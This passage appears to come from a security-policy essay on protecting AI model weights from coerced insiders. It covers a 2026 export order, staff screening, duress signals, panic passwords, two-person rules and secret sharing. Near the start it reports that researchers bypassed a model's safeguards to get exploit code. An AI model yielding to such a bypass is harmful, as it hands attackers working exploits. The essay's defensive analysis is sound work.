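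Few AI engineers will have a record like that, but labs would do well to borrow the board's test of how a person would act under pressure. Nationality and family ties can't establish that. The rest of the system would be harder to copy, because labs have no government investigators, counterintelligence files or independent appeal board.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

For 19 days in June 2026, the US government's attempt to bar foreign nationals from two AI models kept nearly everyone from using them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations for cyber defense. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code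 showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export either model or release it to any foreign national, including those in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied to "foreign national Anthropic employees". According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply.

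The staff restriction relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of a foreign person excludes citizens and lawful residents. In practice, this exempts green card holders but not most people on work visas. The order therefore covered a British engineer on a work visa with no relatives in a hostile state, but not a naturalized American with parents in Beijing.

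None of the published reasons concerned coerced employees. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. An administration official told Axios that the jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, had prompted the action. The official said the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and wanted the models locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses.

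Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. In later tests, every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its foreign employees lost access too. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, summarizing a *New York Times* report, describes managers giving staff several different explanations.

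The order also caused problems outside the company. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked it to lift the restrictions. Anthropic was planning to go public, and Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, points out that investors now had to consider whether the government might switch off the company's main product overnight. According to a letter published by Senator Schiff's office, the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise may have had other causes, but the senators' worry that customers would turn to Chinese models is reasonable.

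The government relaxed the order in two steps. A second letter on 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees, along with a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, foreign employees could therefore use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5.

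The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models. The published account of the settlement does not mention any new vetting of staff.

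Lawyers doubted that the department had the authority to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously said that using software over the internet, without receiving its code or technology, was not an export. The objection is weaker for employees who handle the weights, since giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing the technology, so a future order limited to those employees might be easier to defend in court.

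The government could order American labs to bar foreign employees from the most advanced models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in *The Information* that officials had earlier considered doing this. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June.

### How many people screening would affect

Any rule aimed at people from China would affect a large part of the field. The Economist studied a sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. About 35 percent of the authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, and the same share had one from the United States. The share with a first degree from China was 27 percent in a similar study in 2019.

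A first degree is only a proxy for a person's origin, and it cannot be used to determine their citizenship or where their parents live. Conference authors may also differ from the staff of AI labs, which publish less. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but that list also includes marketing and design staff.

As an invented example, suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, 1,000 of whom have close relatives in a particular country, and that country's government is pressuring one of the 1,000. Excluding the whole group removes the coerced person and 999 others. If one of the remaining 3,000 employees is also under threat, perhaps from a blackmailer or a kidnapper, the lab has lost a quarter of its staff and still employs one of its two coerced insiders.

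In this example, people in the excluded group are three times as likely to be coerced as their colleagues, but 99.9 percent of them are under no pressure.

A defender of exclusion could reply that one stolen model might be worth more than 999 careers. If replacing each excluded employee costs $1 million, the lab would pay about $1 billion to remove one coerced person, which might be worthwhile if that person would otherwise certainly hand over a model worth more. But most of the 1,000 probably cannot copy the weights. If only 40 people at the lab can, and ten of them have relatives in the country, moving those ten to other work would protect the weights from this kind of pressure about as well as excluding all 1,000, at 1 percent of the cost. Requiring all 40 to get a second person's approval before copying the weights would also protect against the blackmailer.

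The conclusion depends on the share of people being coerced, which nobody knows. If the government were coercing 1 in 20, excluding a group of 1,000 would remove 50 coerced people and 950 others. That would still be unfair to the 950, but the lab would have a much stronger reason to restrict its most sensitive jobs.

### The China Initiative and its effect on scientists

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022. The initiative aimed to stop economic espionage and trade secret theft, but prosecutors also charged many academics with hiding links to Chinese institutions. The department never published a full list of cases. *MIT Technology Review* compiled its own in 2021 and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted.

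The other three-quarters were not necessarily innocent, since many cases were still open and some defendants were in China. The initiative also caught real spies, including Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer convicted in 2021 of trying to steal aviation technology. Prosecutors had less success against academics. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2022. When the department ended the initiative, it said that it had found no bias in the prosecutions but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

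*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese descent. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

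Far fewer AI researchers have actually left. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still there and ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. These figures give some reason to doubt predictions of a mass departure, including one by the AI critic Gary Marcus after the Anthropic order. But even a few departures can matter. Sheehan and Zhuang's returnees include Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, now one of China's leading developers.

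The larger change is in the number of Chinese researchers who never move to the United States. The Economist found that 68 percent of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China had stayed there by 2025, up from about a third in 2019. Better universities and jobs in China explain much of this increase, so suspicion in the United States is only part of the cause.

### What US law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act restricts hiring and firing on the basis of citizenship, but it protects only some groups, including citizens, refugees and recent permanent residents. It does not protect engineers on temporary work visas, though Title VII still covers them.

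Both laws make exceptions for certain legal requirements, such as a government contract that requires citizenship or a job that requires a security clearance. Export rules may also require a company to keep an unlicensed employee away from a particular technology, but that does not permit it to reject everyone from a country. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks discriminated against non-citizens.

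Neither law mentions relatives abroad, but a rule against employing people with relatives in China would fall mainly on people of Chinese origin, who could challenge it as national-origin discrimination. In California, where most leading labs are based, people can generally ask for a copy of the report when a lab hires an outside firm to investigate their background. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

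Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would solve the problem Lyons describes, but an engineer who loses access because of a secret file would have little chance to correct a mistake in it. The failed China Initiative cases are a good reason to include some form of appeal.

### Alternatives to exclusion

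A lab can set access by role and apply the same limits to everyone who does a given job. Just Security recommends basic checks for most staff, closer review for people who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, and the strictest scrutiny for the few who can move model weights or disable safeguards. This approach protects against bribery and blackmail as well as threats to relatives, but a lab can't easily limit what researchers learn without slowing their work.

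Even checks based on role can turn into screening by family ties. Just Security models its checks on US arms export rules, under which employees are screened for "substantive contacts" such as regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. An engineer who visits his parents in one of those countries every year and calls them on Sundays meets both descriptions. Reviewers would have to ask what the contacts involve, and whether anyone has made a demand, to avoid excluding him merely for keeping in touch with his parents.

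Government rules also limit a lab's choices. Chinese nationals may need a license to access some technology, and under the arms rules the government's policy is to deny them one. A lab may therefore have to exclude them from certain weapons-related tests, which is a much narrower restriction than barring them from its models.

Voluntary disclosure lets employees tell a small security team about relatives they worry about and agree on a plan before anything happens. Employees who distrust the company won't come forward, and a foreign intelligence service could use the list of disclosures to choose whom to threaten. A lab should record as little as it can and keep the list away from managers who decide on promotions.

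Travel is easier to deal with. A lab can lend staff laptops that hold no company secrets, suspend their access to sensitive systems while they are away, and tell them whom to call if an official questions them. If the lab does this for every trip abroad, no one has to explain why they need these precautions, and travelers can truthfully tell an official that their login does not work. These measures do not protect what a traveler remembers, or parents who live in the destination country.

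Helping employees' families comes closest to addressing the cause of the coercion. A lab could pay for immigration lawyers or help relatives move, but many parents do not want to leave home, and some governments would not let them. US law allows adult citizens, but not green-card holders, to sponsor their parents for permanent residence, so many newer immigrants cannot use that route. Conspicuous help could also draw a government's attention to a family it had ignored, so the employee should decide whether to accept the help.

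### How fear of exclusion discourages reports

If a company excludes people whose relatives could be threatened, an employee who reports a threat to their parents reveals that they belong to the excluded group. They may lose their job and, if they are on a work visa, their right to stay in the country. The threat to their parents would remain. Someone who expects this has a good reason not to report the threat, particularly if the first demand is small.

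Punishing employees for having relatives abroad also risks giving the coercer a second threat. An official who has called an engineer's father can warn the engineer that the lab will dismiss anyone who admits to such a call. Soviet officers similarly threatened to expose John Vassall.

Nobody appears to have measured how much strict screening discourages lab staff from reporting pressure, but invented numbers can illustrate the possible loss. Suppose ten employees come under pressure, and six would report it if they trusted their employer, but only two would if they feared their employer. A strict policy would have to keep at least four of the ten out of sensitive work just to make up for the lost reports. That might be possible if the screening identified exposed people well, but those it missed would be the least likely to come forward.

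Guideline B partly addresses this problem by counting prompt reports of threats in the applicant's favor. A lab could go further and promise that nobody will lose pay or their job for reporting pressure, even if it has to suspend their access while it investigates. Employees will judge the promise by how the lab treats the first person who relies on it.

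## Duress signals and reporting under threat

A strict screening policy can discourage employees from reporting a threat, but a lenient one does not guarantee that they will. An engineer who has just heard a threat against a brother has to choose between doing what the caller wants and telling someone, and the employer's attitude is only one factor in that choice.

### Comply or report

A simple model shows which parts of this choice an employer can change. Let H be the harm the coercer threatens, and let q_c and q_r be the chances that it happens if the employee complies or reports. Complying has other costs, K_c, such as guilt, dismissal or prison. Reporting has other costs too, K_r, such as hours of questioning and the suspicion of colleagues. On average, complying costs q_c × H + K_c and reporting costs q_r × H + K_r, so reporting is better when

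(q_r − q_c)H < K_c − K_r.

The left side is the extra danger that reporting brings. The right side is what the employee saves on everything else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that H = 100, q_c = 0.10, q_r = 0.30, K_c = 15 and K_r = 5. The expected loss is 10 + 15 = 25 from complying and 30 + 5 = 35 from reporting, so the employee complies. If the employer can get the family to safety fast enough to cut q_r to 0.15, the expected loss from reporting falls to 15 + 5 = 20, and the employee reports.

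The employer could also change the result without protecting anyone, by threatening punishments harsh enough to push K_c above 25. This becomes hopeless as the stakes rise, since with H = 1,000, K_c would have to exceed 205. Protection would also have to be better at those stakes, with q_r below 0.11, barely above the 0.10 chance of harm from complying. A parent whose child is in danger will therefore care almost entirely about whether reporting makes things worse for the child.

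The model uses the employee's own estimates of the chances, so a protection plan that staff have never heard of won't affect their decision. It leaves out panic and possible distrust of the employer's promises or the police. It also leaves out the risk that a coercer who gets what he wants might come back for more, which makes complying riskier than it first appears. It counts the harm that a stolen AI model could do to strangers only if the employee would feel guilty about it.

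The model also assumes that the employee must pick only one option. An employee who appears to comply while secretly telling the employer may keep the chance of harm close to q_c and still get help. A duress signal is meant to make this possible.

### Four kinds of signal

A silent alarm is usually a hidden button or a phone app that alerts a security team without making a noise. A button under an office desk doesn't help an employee at home, where a threat to a family is likely to begin. A kidnapper may take the phone before the employee can use the app.

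A spoken code word needs no equipment. For example, an employee on the phone to the security desk might ask about a colleague who does not exist. The person who answers has to recognize the phrase, perhaps years after learning it in training. Employees will raise false alarms if the phrase is common, but a strange phrase may make the coercer suspicious.

A duress PIN opens a door or turns off a building alarm just as the normal PIN does, but also calls for help. Frightened people may forget it or mix up the two numbers. They may also rely on a duress PIN that does not exist, such as their own PIN typed backwards at a cash machine, which is persistently rumored to summon the police. When the US Federal Trade Commission studied the idea in 2010, it found no sign that any bank had ever installed such a system.

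A panic password serves the same purpose at a computer login. Many companies now use hardware keys or fingerprints instead of passwords, so a lab may have to build the signal into another step, such as the request to copy a file.

None of these helps someone who is too frightened to use it. The two officials in the Northern Bank robbery spent most of a working day among colleagues and probably had chances to alert one of them, but gunmen were holding their families, so they had little reason to think raising the alarm was safe.

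### Coercers who know about the signal

A duress signal that works only while it is secret will not work for long in a company with thousands of employees. In *Panic Passwords* (2008), Clark and Hengartner assume that the coercer knows how the system works and that only the passwords are secret. They also assume that the coercer can watch the victim type, demand repeated attempts, and choose at random among the passwords the victim knows.

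The familiar system has one regular password and one panic password. Whether it works under these assumptions depends on what the coercer wants. It works in Clark and Hengartner's example of an office door with a silent alarm. An intruder who must avoid triggering the alarm gains nothing by demanding both codes, since one of them will trigger it. Picking a code at random gives the intruder an even chance of avoiding the alarm, and extra panic codes would lower that chance. The risk of getting caught probably deters most intruders.

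The same system fails against a coercer who can tolerate an alarm and needs only one genuine login, because repeated attempts will eventually produce one. A thief who wants model weights may fit this description, particularly if he is in another country and does not fear the police arriving.

Clark and Hengartner propose a temporary lock for use against a coercer who is short of time. The account locks whenever someone uses two different valid passwords within a set period, in either order. If only the panic password caused a lock, the coercer could infer from a lock that the victim had called for help. The scheme is weaker if the coercer knows that the victim recently logged in normally, as most engineers will have done on a working day. It also does little against someone who can wait for the lock to expire.

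A victim facing a patient coercer needs a different design, with so many panic passwords that the victim never runs out. The simplest version treats every wrong password as a panic password, but then each typing mistake raises an alarm. In Clark and Hengartner's alternative, the password is five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words signal duress, and anything else is treated as an ordinary error. With a dictionary of 25,000 words, such a password is about as hard to guess as the results of 73 coin tosses. Their intuition is that most typing mistakes will produce something that isn't a word, but they did not measure this or test any of their schemes on users.

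A panic login could also open a set of decoy files. Clark and Hengartner offer no general solution for making this work, because a coercer who sees two different sets of files knows that at least one is false. An AI lab could use an older model as a decoy, but anyone able to run it might soon notice the substitution, possibly while the hostage was still in danger.

Password resets can undo all of this, since a coercer may be able to force the victim to request a new one. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to creating and resetting passwords in a controlled place where nobody can pressure the user. At a lab, that probably means going to the security office in person.

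Panic passwords also make bribery a slightly worse investment, because an employee who wants to sell access can't prove to the buyer that a password is the real one.

### Duress alarms in US nuclear rules

Nuclear regulators have required duress alarms for decades at sites that hold the most sensitive material, such as highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites* require them at every staffed entrance to the protected area, for all security patrols and guard stations inside it, and in both of the site's alarm stations.

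Each alarm must register at two separate, continuously staffed stations, so that a single act cannot stop the site from calling for help. The alarms need backup power and must give a warning if somebody tampers with them. Staff must test the duress alarms at the start of every security shift.

These requirements are mainly for guards facing an attack on the site. They do not provide a duress alarm for a scientist at a desk, or for one whose family is being held hostage at home. The detection, communication and testing rules for power reactors do not mention duress alarms. They do require that on-duty security staff can contact both alarm stations at all times. They also prevent an operator in one station from switching off a detector without the agreement of the operator in the other, which would help if someone had coerced the first operator.

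None of these requirements apply to AI labs. A lab could cheaply copy the two receiving stations and the frequent tests, but it would have to extend the signal to engineers, who often work from home.

### Why most signals would be false

Suppose a lab gives all 5,000 of its staff a panic password that sends a duress signal. Each person logs in 250 times a year, and one login in 100,000 sends the signal by accident. The 1.25 million logins will produce 12.5 false alarms a year. If staff send one real signal every ten years, the security team will receive 125 false alarms in that time, so under 1 percent of signals will be real.

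These numbers are invented, and the number of false alarms depends heavily on how often staff trigger the signal by accident. If every wrong password counted as a signal and staff mistyped one login in 100, the lab would get 12,500 false alarms a year and would soon ignore them all.

The lab could also limit the signal to people with access to the weights. For 200 such people, the original accident rate produces one false alarm every two years. If the one real case in ten years occurs in this group, about one signal in six is real. But researchers who know valuable algorithmic secrets and don't have access to the weights would need another way to call for help.

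Each signal deserves a response, even when almost all of them are false. With 12.5 alarms a year, a check that takes two people an hour uses only 25 hours of work a year. The response should be quiet, because locking the account would interrupt an innocent person's work in about 125 cases, and in the one real case it could reveal to the coercer that the employee had asked for help.

After 60 duress signals in a row turn out to be typing mistakes, a team will expect the next one to be a mistake too. Regular drills can help if the person who answers the phone gives the agreed sign of duress in some of them.

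### From the signal to the aftermath

A duress signal should go to a small security team that is always on duty, rather than to the employee's manager, who might call and ask what is wrong while the coercer is listening. At least two people in different places should receive it. The IAEA advises planners to assume that someone involved in the response could be an adversary, and a second recipient makes it harder for that person to suppress the alarm. The IAEA also warns that an insider might report a fake emergency as a distraction, so someone should keep watching the lab's other systems.

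The team then checks, without contacting anyone, where the login came from and what the account is doing. If this does not settle the matter, someone calls the employee about a routine work problem and asks a prearranged question with two innocent-sounding answers, one for a mistake and one for a threat. A plain "I'm fine" doesn't show that the employee is safe, because a coercer may be in the room. If the employee doesn't answer, or gives any answer other than the agreed one for a mistake, the team should treat the threat as real.

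Limiting the employee's access is the most delicate step, because the coercer may punish any sign of resistance. The safest limits apply every day. If copying weights always takes hours and needs another person's approval, the team can extend the delay without arousing suspicion. The lab has to put these limits in place long before any emergency, because it would have no plausible excuse for a delay if it normally completed such requests in seconds.

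At some point the team may have to stop the copying, even at some risk to a hostage. The lab should decide in advance who can give that order, and that person should consult the police if there is time. Promising always to give in to threats would encourage kidnappers, but employees would be less willing to signal if the lab promised never to give in.

The team should call the police as soon as the quiet check fails to rule out a threat. US nuclear sites covered by the duress alarm rules must document their response arrangements with local police. A lab could make similar arrangements with the police and the nearest FBI office, and explain in advance what model weights are. In the first call, the team should tell the police that a coercer may be with the employee or the family, since a patrol car arriving with its siren on could get someone hurt. From then on, the police should lead any negotiation,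 while the lab tells them what the coercer wants and how long the lab can delay.

Someone also has to find the family. This is much faster if employees who chose to name the people they worry about have also left addresses and phone numbers, including those of children's schools, in a file that the lab keeps sealed until an emergency. This preparation lowers q_r in the employee's calculation.

Afterwards the employee may need medical care, counseling and somewhere safe to stay. The lab should temporarily suspend the employee's sensitive access, replace passwords and duress signals, and keep paying the employee. It should also keep the record of the signal and write down the employee's account before memories fade. Investigators will still have to consider whether the employee was a willing accomplice, as the police did with Chris Ward. The lab's lawyers represent the lab, so the employee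 should have an independent lawyer, preferably at the lab's expense.

The IAEA recommends that managers stress the duty to report suspicious behavior without fear of disciplinary action, and that operators consider helping employees in financial, medical or psychological difficulty. It does not describe what to do for an employee who has acted under coercion, so a lab would have to write that part of the plan itself.

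### Kidnapping claims made with cloned voices

Some kidnapping claims that employees receive will be false. In a virtual kidnapping, a criminal pretends to hold someone and demands money before the family can find out that the person is free. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a caller who demanded $1 million while she heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter crying. The daughter was safe on a ski trip. DeStefano believed that the caller had cloned the girl's voice with AI, which now requires only a short recording.

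A caller could just as well demand access to a lab's systems. But if the kidnapping is fake, one successful phone call to the supposed hostage is enough to show that the claim is false.

The FBI bases its advice on that weakness. In December 2024 it recommended that families agree on a secret word or phrase to verify one another's identity. It repeated this advice in a December 2025 notice about criminals who alter photographs from social media to fake proof of a kidnapping. It also urged people to try to contact their relative before paying, consider whether the kidnapper's story makes sense, and save any photographs they receive. In its older guidance on virtual kidnapping, the FBI suggests slowing the conversation down and asking to speak to the victim directly. Anyone who thinks the kidnapping may be real should call the police at once.

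A lab can make threats against relatives easier to handle by letting employees pass them to the security team. If a caller claims to be holding an engineer's brother hostage, the engineer can keep the caller talking while a colleague tries the brother's phone, his office and his neighbors. The team should search for the brother even if the person claiming to be him doesn't give the family's code word, since a real hostage might be too frightened to remember it.

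Families should use one code word to confirm a speaker's identity and a different one to signal that the speaker is under threat. Otherwise a relative who gives the word to prove their identity may set off an emergency, or the family may hear a plea for help as reassurance. A criminal could also clone an engineer's voice, so when a security team makes a quiet check, the agreed answer is better evidence than the sound of the voice.

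### When the law excuses a coerced act

An employee who has already copied something under threat may face prosecution. The Ninth Circuit's *5.7 Duress, Coercion, or Compulsion (Legal Excuse)*, a model instruction for federal juries in California and other western states, sets out the usual elements of the duress defense. At the time of the crime:

- somebody was threatening to kill or seriously injure the defendant or a relative, and the danger was immediate or close at hand
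- the defendant had good reason to fear that the threat was real
- the defendant had no reasonable opportunity to escape the threatened harm.

Defendants who claim duress must offer some evidence for each element of the defense before trial, or the judge can keep it from the jury. They must then persuade the jury that each element is more likely true than not. The Supreme Court settled this burden of proof in *Dixon v. United States* (2006). Keshia Dixon had bought guns illegally and said her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters. She argued that prosecutors should have to disprove duress beyond a reasonable doubt. The court rejected this by seven votes to two, with Justices Breyer and Souter dissenting (Supreme Court docket *No. 05-7053*). The majority reasoned that someone who acts under duress still knows what they are doing, so duress excuses the crime without disproving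 any element of it.

A hostage at gunpoint fits the elements of duress well. The third element, the lack of a reasonable way out, is harder to prove, as it was in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Ibarra-Pino* (2011). Border officers found 69 kilograms of marijuana in a car that Ibarra-Pino was driving in from Mexico. He said that men had threatened to kill him and his family unless he drove it. According to Willamette Law Online (2011), the appeals court thought the trial judge was wrong to require him to surrender at the border, but it upheld the conviction because he had not shown that he lacked a reasonable way out, such as contacting the authorities.

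The duress defense often does not cover slow pressure on relatives abroad, because such pressure seldom threatens anyone's life and leaves months to seek help. An engineer in San Francisco can easily visit an FBI office, but it is less clear whether that counts as escape when the threatened relative is in Wuhan.

One appeals court has taken this difficulty seriously. Chi Tong Kuok, a businessman from Macau, spent years buying American military equipment for export to China without a license. Agents arrested him at Atlanta airport in 2009 while he was on his way to collect an encryption device. According to his lawyer, whose account Judge Jay Bybee (2012) sets out in *USA v. Chi Kuok*, Kuok began by doing favors for a man named Zheng, who presented himself as a Chinese cultural official. The lawyer said that Kuok signed a promise to find certain items during a drunken dinner and afterward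 tried to withdraw. Zheng then telephoned Kuok's wife, and when Kuok objected, asked whether he was afraid "we're going to hurt her".

For several years, by this account, Zheng showed Kuok reports on his wife's movements and photographs of the family in public. Around 2002, Zheng said that relatives of people who refused were taken to a "black jail", a secret detention site. In 2005 and again in 2007, Kuok asked to stop. He did not go to the local police because he believed that the Chinese government controlled them.

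The trial judge would not let Kuok present evidence of duress to the jury, which convicted him. The appeals court ordered a new trial on two counts and threw out the other two for unrelated reasons. Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Kuok* (2012) summarizes the ruling as allowing a defendant to present a duress defense to a jury if he "has alleged facts sufficient" to support it. Prosecutors had argued that Kuok should have gone to the American authorities when he landed. The court replied that this "may be unreasonable" while his family remained within reach of Chinese officials.

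Kuok pleaded guilty before his new trial, according to the Export Law Blog's *Chinese Man Pleads Guilty To Export Charges After Ninth Circuit Remand*, so no jury decided whether he was telling the truth. The plea agreement proposed at most 46 months in prison, down from his original sentence of 96 months, and he had already served 36. Accepting it would make sense even if his story was true, because a public trial would have required him to accuse the officials who could still reach his family.

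Kuok had no authorized access to the equipment, so he was not an insider, but his account is an unusually detailed allegation that a state threatened relatives to obtain technology. The ruling shows that years of gradual pressure do not automatically rule out a duress defense. It is less helpful to an engineer whose relatives face bureaucratic harassment, because Kuok alleged that officials had threatened to jail and harm his wife.

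A duress signal could help or hurt an employee in court. A signal sent during the crime is strong evidence that the fear was real. But if the lab provides a signal and the employee does not use it, a prosecutor may argue that the employee had a reasonable way to escape. A lab can state in its policy that not using the signal does not mean the employee acted willingly, but the policy would not bind a prosecutor.

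### What can be done for relatives abroad

A duress signal is nearly useless against a state that can reach an engineer's mother at any time. In the model, reporting may barely reduce q_r, and may increase it if the state's officials learn of the report.

The FBI takes reports of foreign governments threatening people in the United States, including through relatives abroad. If a detained relative is an American citizen, US consular staff can ask to visit them, although a state that also considers the person its own citizen may refuse. The United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention can send a government an urgent appeal about someone in custody. Human rights organizations can find local lawyers or publicize a case, and friendly governments sometimes grant visas to relatives who can leave.

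Most of these measures depend on embarrassing or persuading the government responsible, which may not care. Publicity can also make matters worse, so the employee and, where possible, the relative should decide whether to use it. An employer can pay for advice and make introductions, but it cannot promise that the relative will be safe.

An engineer under this kind of pressure usually has time to talk and needs a private conversation more than a hidden alarm. The lab should name someone staff can approach before deciding whether to report anything, ideally an outside lawyer who can explain the consequences in confidence. The best time to approach that person is after the first odd request. If Kuok had worked for an American company, a good time to ask for help would have been when he signed the promise after dinner, before anybody had mentioned a black jail.

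Early reporting still helps when nobody can protect the relative. The lab can move the engineer away from the material the officials want, and the FBI may learn who else the officials have approached. The engineer also gains a dated record that will be far more convincing than an explanation offered after an arrest.

### No published procedure at an AI lab

No AI lab appears to have published a procedure for employees under duress. Labs have published commitments to protect model weights, and they may well have private plans for kidnapping and extortion. Outsiders cannot tell whether any such plans cover threats against an engineer's parents, or whether an engineer who reports a threat would keep their job.

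Labs have good reason to keep their code words and alarm layouts secret, but much less reason to hide that they have a plan, because a well-designed duress signal should work even when the coercer knows that one exists. A lab could publish the promises that matter most to a frightened employee: who will take the call, what the company will do for the family, and how it will treat the person who reports. Spouses and former employees, who may also receive threats, could then find out whom to call without needing the company's internal website.

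## Limiting what one coerced employee can do

A duress signal helps only after somebody has made a threat. A lab can also give criminals and spies less reason to make threats by setting up its systems so that no single employee can hand over the model weights. This deters them only if they know about the restriction.

### The advantage of being unable to comply

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone who visibly cannot give in may fare better than someone who can. Having more options usually helps, but an opponent can exploit the option of giving in.

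The philosopher Derek Parfit turned this into a story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so threats no longer influence what he does and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. A safe that the man could not open would also have worked, if the robber had known before he came that the man could not open it.

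Florida law applies the idea to convenience stores that are open late at night. They must keep cash in a drop safe or similar device, and post a notice at the entrance that the register holds $50 or less. Around 1970, many American bus companies began requiring passengers to put the exact fare into a locked box that the driver could not open, and robberies of drivers fell sharply. In New York some of the robbers may have moved to the subway, so the change probably protected drivers better than it protected everyone else.

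Making a control known to potential coercers matters as much as the control itself. Let V be what the target is worth to a coercer, C the cost of the operation and p the coercer's own estimate of the chance of success. The operation is worthwhile to the coercer if pV is greater than C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is $20 million, C is $1 million and p is 0.5. The coercer then expects to gain $10 million, before subtracting the $1 million cost. If a new approval rule cuts the true chance of success to 0.04, the expected gain falls to $800,000, which is less than the cost. But this deters only coercers who know about the rule, because the others will still estimate p at 0.5.

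A rule that nobody can copy model weights alone deters a coercer only if he knows about it. Otherwise he still expects $10 million, takes the hostage, and learns about the rule when the engineer fails to deliver. The weights stay protected, but the family may be in more danger than if the engineer had been able to comply. A lab should therefore announce the rule while keeping quiet about who approves what. Every company would like criminals to think it is well protected, so outside audits would make the announcement more believable.

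Publicity is less likely to deter a state that threatens relatives at home. Visiting an engineer's father takes the local police almost no effort, so even a 1 percent chance of success may seem worth it.

### The two-person rule

In the launch centers for American Minuteman nuclear missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch also normally needs the agreement of a second crew in another underground center miles away, so overpowering one crew would not be enough. Northern Bank had a two-person rule but didn't keep the two officials far apart, and the gang brought both to the same house.

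A lab could require a second engineer to approve any request to copy model weights to another system. An engineer under threat then couldn't quietly make the copy with a few commands. The second engineer is probably not under threat and can ask what the copy is for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend such a rule for a lab's most sensitive research, starting at the fourth of their five security levels. At the fifth, they also apply it to data that staff carry between isolated systems, and they call for checks of the storage device before and after each transfer.

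The staff time the rule takes depends on how often it applies. If engineers open files of weights 200 times a day and a proper check takes five minutes, approving every request would take almost 17 hours a day, the work of two full-time people, and the engineers would have to wait each time. Approvers who see 200 ordinary requests a day will soon stop reading them. If the rule applies only when weights leave the protected system, perhaps twice a week, the checks take ten minutes a week and approvers can examine each request carefully.

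The lab can also choose the approver at random. If 20 people can approve a request and a coercer controls one of them, the request has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching that person. Repeated requests would eventually reach that person, so the system should send any repeated request to the original approver and alert the security team.

The rule covers only the actions the lab has thought to list. An engineer may handle weights while repairing a system, or change a few lines of training code that a reviewer has no reason to question. The approver may also believe a false explanation, as the guards in Belfast did. An AI agent working under the engineer's account should not count as the second person, because whoever controls the engineer also controls the agent.

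### Threshold schemes

When software enforces a two-person rule, anyone who can change the program can remove the check for a second approval. A threshold scheme relies on cryptography instead. The lab encrypts the weights and splits the decryption key among several people, so that no one of them can decrypt the weights alone.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). He began with a puzzle about 11 scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each person a single share.

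It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The lab picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

y = 7 + 3x.

The secret is 7, the line's height at x = 0. The three people get the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The first two people see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so they go back one step from 10 and find 7. The first and third see a rise of 6 over two steps and reach the same answer.

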